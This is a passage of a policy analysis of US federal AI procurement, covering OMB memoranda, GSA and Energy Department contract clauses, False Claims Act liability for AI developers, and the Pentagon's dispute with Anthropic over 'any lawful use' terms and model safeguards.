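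Agencies are also limited in what they can ask to see. OMB told agencies in December 2025 not to require vendors to hand over sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). Goodwin and Salem argue that FAR Part 12 is poorly suited to compelling disclosure of training data or audit logs, since ordinary customers don't receive them. They recommend that agencies buy AI for consequential decisions under FAR Part 15, which allows wide negotiation but takes longer.

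A supplier can agree to more than its usual terms, and may do so to win a sale. Goodwin and Salem therefore overstate the obstacle when they conclude that special AI terms fail because they are added to commercial purchasing. Their argument is stronger when an agency doesn't ask for extra access or can't pay for it, since the agency then gets only what every other customer gets.

Agencies do not always apply the checks they already have. The VA's inspector general found in June 2026 that the department had failed to classify its chatbot, VA GPT, as a high-impact use of AI, a label that triggers OMB's closer oversight. VA leaders had compared chat tools to a search engine, an analogy the inspector general called "flawed", according to *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026), a Washington Technology opinion article about the finding.

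GAO also asked whether agencies were learning from one another. OMB had told them to share knowledge about AI purchases, including model contract clauses, through an online repository that GSA would develop. Officials at the Pentagon, Homeland Security, the VA and GSA said they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require anyone to collect lessons from those purchases. GAO checked the policies and found no such requirement, although some described the practice as useful.

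The VA and FEMA both failed to record useful lessons from AI they had purchased. In January 2023, the VA retired a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking because it judged that the improvement over existing tools did not justify the cost. Nobody recorded the lessons, even though the VA had several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide. At FEMA, staff found that a model for assessing storm damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwellings. They told the vendor but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract.

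GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons and submit them to the repository, and all four agreed. This would help agencies write better contract clauses, but it would not provide the staff to check whether developers complied.

### When a broken promise becomes fraud

The government has a stronger remedy than an ordinary contract claim when a supplier hides a breach and asks for payment anyway. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a materially false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one, owes triple damages plus a fine for each claim. Private citizens can sue in the government's name and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives employees who know about a false claim a reason to report it.

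Suppose a developer promises an agency that its model will refuse to write malicious software and that it will report any weakening of that safeguard within seven days. It later weakens the safeguard to save computing costs, tells nobody, and after the deadline bills the agency for "secured model service". The agency did receive a model, but the bill's description is misleading because it omits the weakened safeguard. If a court put the agency's loss at $2 million, the developer would owe three times that, $6 million, plus the fines.

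The Supreme Court approved this way of proving fraud, known as implied false certification, in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific therapies without disclosing that the staff who provided them lacked the required qualifications. A teenage patient died after a reaction to medication prescribed there, and her parents sued. The justices held unanimously that a bill can be fraudulent if it makes specific representations about a service and omits violations, when the omission makes those representations misleading half-truths.

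The Court then narrowed liability by requiring that the violation be material. Mann explains in *Justices chart their own path in narrowing recovery for implied fraud* that the violation must be serious enough that the government would actually have withheld payment, not just had the right to. The Court's example was a contractor that must use American-made staplers but uses foreign ones. If officials pay such bills while knowing about the staplers, the breach is probably immaterial, even if the contract makes compliance a condition of payment. But a requirement that guns must shoot can be material even if it is unwritten.

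This weakens OMB's instruction to label AI terms as material. A court will consider the label, but it will also look at how officials respond when they learn of a breach. A March 2026 executive order on diversity programmes has the same problem, because its contract clause declares its requirements material. Fox Rothschild's *FCA 101 Materiality* (2026) contrasts that declaration with *Escobar*, under which such wording does not by itself decide materiality.

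*Escobar at Ten* (Benedetto, McHale and Schapiro, 2026), a review of ten years of cases, found that lower courts have since concentrated on whether a violation goes to the essence of the bargain. In one case, a security company billed for guards at an airbase in Iraq who had not met the contract's marksmanship standard. The appeals court let the case proceed because the government would obviously care whether guards in a combat zone could shoot accurately. In another, a military contractor had allegedly inflated its headcounts, but the figures did not affect what it billed. The court found them immaterial, even if the contractor had falsified them on purpose.

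A developer that secretly removed a security safeguard would look more like the company with the untrained guards. A promise that a model will be "truthful" or "neutral" is much harder to enforce in court. Suppose an agency's model gives four wrong answers in a hundred. The promise sets no error rate, so it is unclear whether the developer has broken it. The agency knew when it bought the model that language models make mistakes, and it may have kept paying after it saw some. *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* (Fina and Suzor, 2025) argues that accepting the risk in this way could defeat a claim on materiality grounds.

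Fina and Suzor, who work at the law firm Miller Shah, also expect it to be hard to prove what a developer knew. Its engineers may not understand why a model produces a particular answer, and the company could argue that a bias emerged unintentionally. The developer may also have updated or replaced the model by the time of a lawsuit, so plaintiffs would need preserved copies, training data and records of its outputs. The developer would call some of these trade secrets. If an official made the final decision with the model's help, the developer could blame the official's judgement for the harm.

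Internal documents could overcome some of these problems. In a 2023 case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the defendant actually believed, even if its lawyers can later find a reasonable reading of an ambiguous rule. A developer whose own tests showed a model failing would risk liability by telling an agency that the model had passed. Frontier developers test their models extensively before release, so such records probably exist. But some courts also require proof that a company knew the term it broke mattered to the government, and Benedetto and colleagues found that the result can depend on where the case is heard.

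### Contract terms that carry real penalties

Contract terms can have considerable force when someone checks compliance and false answers are penalised. FedRAMP built a market in cloud services around independent security assessments, which vendors accepted. Fraud liability has had a similar effect in industries whose promises are easy to verify. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that two asphalt companies agreed in February to pay $30 million over allegations that they had skipped mix-design tests for federally funded roads in Ohio and submitted copied data instead. A container manufacturer paid $2.6 million over allegations that it had shipped goods on cheaper foreign-flagged vessels when its defence contracts required American ones.

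The contracts in the Ohio case required particular tests, and the companies allegedly invented the results, so nobody had to decide what makes a road good. An AI clause could work the same way if it required a developer to run a named evaluation before each update, preserve the tested version and report the score. The agency could then prove that a report was false without proving how the model ought to behave. However, a developer could pass the named test and still supply a model that behaves badly elsewhere.

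Government buyers can also improve. After its early difficulties, the Maven team wrote performance requirements into later contracts and gave several vendors small awards to test their products before committing to a larger purchase. Central testing would extend this benefit to agencies that lack data scientists. Officials at all five agencies described shortages of experts to GAO, which is a reason to set up central testing.

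Fraud liability can even reach a developer that has never sold anything to the government. O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026) notes that the Act covers those who "cause" a false claim. A developer could be liable if it knows a contractor's product must meet federal requirements and misleads the contractor about its model. The lack of privity that defeated Avue's claim against the FDA would not protect a developer from the government.

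The government won $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments in fiscal year 2025, and whistleblowers had filed more than 780 new cases in fiscal 2026 by April. But much of the money comes from health care, where billing codes describe exactly what a provider claims to have done. AI services have no equivalent yet. The Act's whistleblower provisions also face a constitutional challenge. The 11th Circuit rejected an Appointments Clause argument against them on September 1, 2026, but Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* reports that other arguments remain undecided there and in two other circuits.

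Broad policy terms can produce settlements too. In April 2026 a technology company agreed to pay about $17.1 million over allegations that its employment practices violated anti-discrimination terms in its federal contracts. The settlement was the first under an initiative the Justice Department began in 2025, and it covered conduct since January 2019. Because the company settled, no court decided whether the terms were material. The case suggests that a developer should take even a loosely worded clause seriously. But it also supports the critics' complaint about durability, since the pressure to comply rose when a new administration began enforcing the terms in a new way.

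None of these penalties applies when the government breaks a promise. If an agency breaches a developer's usage policy by building files on protesters, neither the developer nor a whistleblower can sue it under the False Claims Act, because the agency has submitted no claim for payment.

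## The dispute over who decides how the military may use a model

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote in the Pentagon's January 9 AI strategy memorandum that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He told the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. Defense One had mistakenly reported that he gave this job to the research chief.

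Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as truthful AI used securely and within the laws that govern the Department of War. "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars," he added (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*).

This policy leaves room for some safeguards. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in February that he wanted guardrails "tuned for military applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help rank targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for the public but unhelpful to an officer whose job is to rank them.

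### Why the Pentagon wants every lawful use

Michael's main argument is that company restrictions on military use are undemocratic. Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write the regulations and the military complies. An unelected company that adds its own restrictions would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed", he said.

He also argues that surveillance statutes and the Pentagon's long-standing rules on autonomous weapons already deal with the uses that worry developers. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, wrote on February 26 that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* also quotes him as saying that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.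 If they are right, a developer loses little by accepting a lawful-use term.

The Pentagon also worries that a supplier could fail troops during an operation. Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the Pentagon had authorised for classified work. Michael told Fortune (2026) that he had asked himself what would happen in a future fight if the software went down or "some refusal happened". He took the question to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised how much they depended on one company.

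Michael does not think case-by-case permission would solve this. During three months of talks, he described a scenario to Anthropic in which the United States has 90 seconds to stop a Chinese hypersonic missile, too little time for a human operator to pick out the target. By his account in The Republic, Anthropic offered exceptions for missile defence and then for drone swarms. He replied that exceptions would not work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of this account.

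The fear of a failure during an operation justifies less than the Pentagon asks for. A restriction in a contract cannot stop a missile defence system from firing, and only gives the supplier grounds to complain or withdraw later. An operation could be disrupted if the model has been trained to refuse, a filter blocks a request or the developer switches the service off, and a lawful-use term does not by itself prevent any of these. The Pentagon also has other ways to guard against interference. Michael told a U.S. Senate hearing in March that the Pentagon had stopped Anthropic's updates and frozen the code it was using. However, freezing a model does not remove refusals it has already learned, so the Pentagon would still need a say in how the developer trains it.

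### The two uses Anthropic excluded

Anthropic would not agree to mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Fully autonomous weapons select and engage targets with no human in the loop. Amodei, the company's chief executive, did not object to partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, or to lawful foreign intelligence work. He said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

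Anthropic's general usage policy is much stricter. As Breaking Defense noted, it forbids customers to use Claude for designing weapons, tracking anyone's location without consent or battlefield management. But the company had been loosening its rules for national security customers since at least June 2024. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying sabotage campaigns or giving warning of military activity. The restrictions on disinformation campaigns and weapons remained. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* introduced models built for classified work, which had gone through the same safety testing as the company's other models.

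By February 2026, according to Amodei, the military was using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. In a later court complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic said it had largely accepted "all lawful use" apart from the two exclusions. The two sides were therefore much closer than the general usage policy suggests.

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. He argued that today's frontier models make too many mistakes to choose targets alone, and that supplying them for this would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic had never tested Claude for either excluded use, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

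The Pentagon can run its own tests, and its Directive 3000.09 requires testing before it deploys autonomous weapons. But in his January memorandum, Hegseth told staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". A developer might reasonably doubt that the Pentagon would wait for good test results. Amodei said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability. The 90-second deadline in Michael's missile scenario is a reason to automate the response, but it is not evidence that a language model would pick the right target.

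Amodei argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can assemble millions of them into a picture of any person's life. Parnell said that mass surveillance is illegal, but that leaves open whether analysing purchased data counts as surveillance. Michael's complaint that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk-collect public information on people" with its system suggests that the two sides did disagree about this.

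The law on weapons is also looser than Michael implies. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth (Warren (2026)) that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and can rewrite the directive. For these weapons, "any lawful use" therefore comes close to meaning any use the Pentagon chooses to allow.

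Developers also claim a seller's ordinary freedom to decline some business. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose contractors who share its vision. A firm that won't sell for one purpose does not impose that limit on anyone else, because the government can buy from a competitor. Michael's democratic argument is therefore strongest when there is no competitor, as on the classified networks before 2026.

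A supplier may also have practical reasons to ask how the military uses its model. Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon worsened in February after the company reportedly asked how US forces had used Claude in capturing Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology saw no reason for anger. She argued in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI* that a supplier of new and unpredictable technology should be able to ask what the customer is trying to do, so that it can help the customer do it safely.

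Some critics agree with Anthropic on the limits but with the Pentagon on who should set them. The Tech Policy Press essay *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* supports both exclusions but argues that the people and their elected representatives should decide such matters, not a company's board. This argument supports legislation by Congress more than it supports a lawful-use term, which leaves the decision to the executive branch wherever Congress has not acted.

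### What the other developers signed

The disagreement grew out of the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on more than 400 pages of contract records obtained through a lawsuit, reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also agreed to brief officials on their models, join simulated crisis exercises and forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. The forecasts still give the Pentagon some of the developers' knowledge about where models fail, without giving developers a veto.

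The dispute began when the Pentagon sought to extend the work to classified networks. OpenAI signed its amendment on February 27, 2026 and published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It announced three red lines: its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. It also said that, as technical safeguards, the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI operates its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

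Google reached its own agreement for classified work in April. The contract has not been published, but The Information, a technology news outlet, reported some of its wording. xAI had agreed to terms in February, but no comparable extracts are public.

OpenAI's contract restricts autonomous weapons less than its own red line does. Under the published clause, the military will not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing where none of these requires human control. OpenAI relies on its cloud-only arrangement to cover those cases, because it believes a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. That arrangement is less reassuring for a weapon with a dependable data link, which might be able to use a model in the cloud.

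OpenAI also says its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so that later changes could not loosen the limits. The extracts only partly support this. The sentence on testing cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date.

Google's wording appears weaker. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes the reported clause, under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty. Google also has no right under the contract to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions",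 according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

OpenAI obtained more protection against surveillance, but only after signing its contract. The original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information under existing legal authorities, which added little to the law. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new text covers tracking people with commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's example. But it applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, and it begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". It might not cover a program aimed at foreigners that also collected Americans' data. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon's AI contracts allow this kind of incidental surveillance.

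OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. The Intercept (2026) noted in March that outsiders could not tell whether this promise was binding without seeing the full contract. When a member of the public pressed for the wording, OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan replied that she did not feel obliged to share it.

The companies differ most over who controls the technical safeguards. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over them, whereas Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Because enforcement depends largely on these safeguards, control over them may matter more than the wording on prohibited uses.

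The Pentagon wanted looser safeguards from OpenAI too. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one contract document described models for national security work that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase, and the Pentagon said no active contract with the company contained it. A Justice Department lawyer had confirmed the document as the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours. The government blacked out the text under the same heading in the February 27 amendment, along with the whole section on "System Oversight", so the documents do not show what OpenAI finally accepted.

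On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, allows "lawful operational use" and refers to "full and effective use" of the companies' technology, but it includes no contract text. Several of the eight mainly host other firms' models, and the Miami Herald observed that the agreements with the model makers will determine how the military uses AI.

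Warren asked in her letter for the full terms and whether they were the same for all eight companies. She also asked whether any had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to offer Anthropic. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer its own terms to every developer. The answers would help show whether Anthropic lost the business because of the limits themselves or because it insisted on stating them in the contract.

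The new agreements also changed the bargaining, because with several developers on the classified networks, the Pentagon would lose less if any one of them refused. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

### NSPM-11 and the power to end contracts

President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all defence and intelligence agencies on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he told them to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

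The memorandum enforces these policies through the termination rule Tillipman cited, which applies to companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies. Agencies can end a contract for default, which means the supplier is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a developer cannot avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires them, for example to meet an operational need, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

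Trump did not define "pattern of conduct". The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the rule as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and notes that many see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. Under that interpretation, one refusal to accept a new term might not count as a pattern.

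The rule could also create problems for companies that did sign. OpenAI says it runs and updates filters that can block the military's requests, which looks like a power to "prevent use" of the system. If the government must approve those updates, OpenAI has less discretion than it claims, and if not, the agreement fits poorly with the president's policy. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will write the memorandum's policies into contracts, which would require OpenAI and the government to settle whether the updates need approval.

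The memorandum also weakens the argument that existing rules provide enough protection. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and rescinded President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, along with its associated guidance. The president could take both steps without a vote in Congress.

Yet the same document also requires agencies to adopt reliable, controllable AI and forbids them to use it for unlawful surveillance. An agency could in principle cite those policies to drop a developer whose models kept failing safety tests. A future president could use the same power to drop developers that supply models for fully autonomous weapons. Evidence that developers will do a great deal to keep federal business therefore shows only that they are likely to do what the government wants, whether that means more safeguards or fewer. It does not show that federal buying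 makes AI safer.

Agencies can put opposing pressures on a developer at the same time. If a developer loosened a model's safeguards at the Pentagon's request and sold the same version to civilian agencies under GSA's clause, it would have to report the change to those agencies.

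## What the terms require of developers, from the OMB memoranda to the GSA clause

Civilian agencies' terms for buying AI mostly govern how a model serves the agency that pays for it. A few affect how a developer trains its models, but these concern accuracy and political neutrality. None of the main terms requires a developer to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, protect it from theft or delay a launch. One draft term would have affected training much more, but it would have weakened safeguards.

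The terms come from three OMB memoranda and from the clauses that the Energy Department and GSA wrote to put OMB's instructions into contracts.

### The three OMB memoranda

In the autumn of 2024, under President Biden, OMB issued the earliest memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. It applied Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the 2022 Advancing American AI Act to federal purchasing. It covered most AI that agencies bought but exempted national security systems, AI that a contractor happened to use in its own work, and common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests the next phrase.

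The strictest requirements applied to AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit. Agencies had to get enough documentation from the supplier to assess the system, and OMB wanted suppliers to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. For generative AI, OMB also advised agencies to ask how the supplier had trained and tested the model, including the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

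Those questions about training and red-teaming had little time to affect any contract, because M-24-18 applied to solicitations issued from March 23, 2025, and OMB rescinded it on April 3.

President Trump had ordered OMB that January to revise Biden's AI memoranda. The replacement, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, has much the same exemptions. OMB kept the ban on using an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's consent, and the measures to stop agencies becoming dependent on one vendor. It merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single category, "high-impact" AI, and dropped the separate advice on generative AI. It added a preference for AI developed and produced in the United States.

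Under M-25-22, agencies do most of the risk management. An agency that wants AI to help decide benefit claims has to test the system and assess its effects, and the supplier has to give the agency the information and access it needs to do so. A developer that sells the same agency a chatbot for drafting emails may have little to do beyond protecting the agency's data and giving notice before adding new AI features.

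M-26-04, the December 2025 memorandum on "unbiased AI", supplements M-25-22 and applies more widely. Vought told agencies to include terms on truthfulness and neutrality in the contract for any large language model they buy, whatever its intended use, even a chatbot used for email. Where practicable, agencies should also add the terms to existing contracts, at the latest before using an option to extend them.

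The exemptions in M-26-04 differ slightly from those in the earlier memoranda. National security systems are exempt, but OMB encourages agencies to apply the terms to them where they can. Agencies need not apply the terms to a model they obtain under a free open-source licence, though they should check it against the principles before using it. OMB also excluded agencies' regulation of how others use AI, explicitly limiting the memorandum to what the government buys. M-26-04 expires after two years, on December 11, 2027.

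### The unbiased AI principles

The 2025 executive order set out two principles, which M-26-04 repeats. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in its answers unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

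For example, a model can write a one-sided speech in favour of a carbon tax if an official asks for one. A developer would break the neutrality principle if it secretly instructed the model to favour carbon taxes whenever anyone asked about energy. If it published that instruction where users could easily find it, the exception might apply. The executive order lets vendors meet this part of the principle by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything.

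The neutrality principle affects how developers build models, since a developer can encode a judgment through training as well as through a system prompt. But it covers only intentional choices, and a developer can sometimes avoid a violation by disclosing them. A political slant that emerges by accident from the training data would not violate the neutrality principle, though the resulting answers might violate the truth-seeking principle.

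To check compliance, agencies must ask every vendor for a minimum set of materials:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

Frontier developers already publish usage policies, model or system cards and user guides for their commercial products, so the minimum tier requires little of them beyond supplying these documents and an address for complaints.

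An agency can ask for more information if its planned use calls for it, for example because the public will talk to the model directly. This enhanced tier covers how the vendor trained the model to give factual answers, what the model's safety filters block, and how the model scored on bias tests. An agency can also ask whether any training took place abroad, whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules, and what a reseller added to the model. These requests should stay close to the two principles. The list includes red-teaming only as a way to find biased answers.

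Under the enhanced tier, an agency could therefore learn whether a developer had tested its model for political slant in several languages. To learn whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, the agency would have to rely on the system card. The answer is often there, because the leading developers include tests of dangerous abilities in their cards. But they choose which tests to run and how much to publish, and M-26-04 does not require them to test for these abilities or publish the results.

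OMB sensibly tells agencies to avoid demanding model weights "where practicable". Weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, every extra copy gives thieves another target, and an agency can test a model for bias without them. But this instruction doesn't ensure that the developer protects its weights from spies. An agency could ask for an independent audit of the developer's security without seeing the weights, but M-26-04 does not include such an audit in either tier.

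### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department's clause of May 2026 turns OMB's instructions into contractual obligations the department can enforce. It requires suppliers to comply with the unbiased AI principles and makes compliance material to payment.

The clause applies to subcontractors at every tier, so it reaches developers more directly than OMB's instructions do. Its requirement to give advance notice of material changes also covers safety, which OMB's two principles do not. If a developer planned to let its model answer more questions about hacking, the department should hear about it in advance.

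The department could then object to the change or look for another supplier. But the notice duty does not let it veto the change, because the duty only requires the developer to give proper notice.

### Use rights and refusals in the GSA clause

GSA's clause matters more than the Energy Department's because GSA intends to use it in its government-wide contract vehicles, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains. GSA published a draft on March 6, 2026, and a heavily revised one on June 17. It announced the final version on September 28, according to the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Government Contracts.

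The March draft would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's commercial terms. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) notes that this licence resembled a condition Anthropic had opposed in its dispute with the Pentagon. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* adds, under the heading "Vendor safety policies are overridden", that the clause would have prevailed over any conflicting term.

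GSA also proposed barring systems from refusing to produce an output because of their supplier's policies. Suppose an official asked a model to list the weak points in a water utility's control software, and the model declined because its developer forbids help with hacking. The official might have a good reason, such as warning the utility. Under the March draft, the refusal could have put the contractor in breach.

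To meet that requirement, a developer would have had to retrain the model for government customers or make it less restrictive for everyone. Changing the usage policy would not have been enough, because models learn many of their refusals in training. No other term in the memoranda or clauses would have interfered as much with how developers build models.

GSA withdrew both terms after the first round of comments. The June draft omitted the "any lawful" licence, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the rule against refusals was also removed. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence that replaced the original.

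The "any lawful" licence does not appear to have returned in the final clause, since Will's account of the main changes since June does not mention it. The clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A usage policy that forbids compiling files on protesters would conflict with a licence for every lawful purpose, but without that licence the restriction can probably remain in force.

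A developer selling to civilian agencies through GSA can therefore keep limits on use that the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy would rule out. An agency can still negotiate for broader rights, since the clause only removes the automatic grant of those rights.

### American-made AI

GSA took the idea of American-made AI from M-25-22 but made it much stricter. OMB had asked agencies to prefer American products. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), cited M-25-22 in defining "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* reports that the draft banned foreign AI components.

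Such a ban is hard to comply with. An American company may build its product on a model that a Chinese laboratory released for anyone to download, or use a small open-source component with contributors in a dozen countries. A contractor several steps away from the developer may not know what the product contains.

The June draft replaced the ban with a preference for American models, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) notes that the draft also set criteria for judging whether a model was under US control. PSC described the new approach as risk-based screening of foreign ownership.

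*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies still worried that the clause could exclude open-source AI. GSA responded in the final clause by defining two kinds of open model. The developer of a "fully open" model publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data, whereas the developer of an "open-weight" model publishes the weights but not the code and data behind them.

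A prime contractor does not have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to fully open models or open-source components. This exception is limited because it excludes open-weight models, which include most of the strongest downloadable models. GSA's distinction has a security rationale, since outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for signs of tampering but cannot do so when the developer has published only the weights.

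### Neutrality after two rounds of comments

The March draft of the clause included the unbiased AI principles. In June, GSA removed wording about diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). But Pullin and colleagues found that the neutrality duty had become stricter.

Contractors, developers and civil liberties groups submitted more than 75 comments over the summer, and several of them criticised the "unbiased AI principles". GSA then removed most mentions of the principles and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model that prioritises accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when users ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty.

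Tillipman responded to the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). A promise of reasonable efforts is easier to keep than a promise of neutrality, because a developer can show what it tried, but it is also harder for an agency to enforce. For commercial reasons, every frontier developer already trains its models to be accurate, so these developers may not have to change anything.

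Officials retain some political discretion. Contractors must provide documents and testing methods related to the unbiased AI principles on request, and the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, but that the final version left less room for this than the drafts had.

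The promise developers make to the Energy Department is still based on the full principles. A developer that sells to both the department and GSA's customers could therefore owe the department neutrality but owe GSA's customers only reasonable efforts at accuracy. It probably supplies both with much the same model, so the stricter promise may determine how it trains that model.

### Flow-down and the firm that trained the model

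Baker Botts illustrated the flow-down problem in the March draft with a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the VA through GSA's schedule. The tool runs on another firm's model, which the company uses under a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. Under the draft, the company would have had to certify that the model's supplier complied with every part of the clause.

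In June GSA named the roles the clause applied to. Letson and colleagues warned that the clause's requirements would have to pass down the whole supply chain to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including firms with no direct link to the prime contract. This was particularly difficult for open-weight models, because a developer that puts its weights online may never learn that a contractor has downloaded them, so it has no occasion to sign anything. PSC called the flow-down obligations for such developers unworkable, and ACT asked GSA in *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) to exempt open-model developers that do not host a service.

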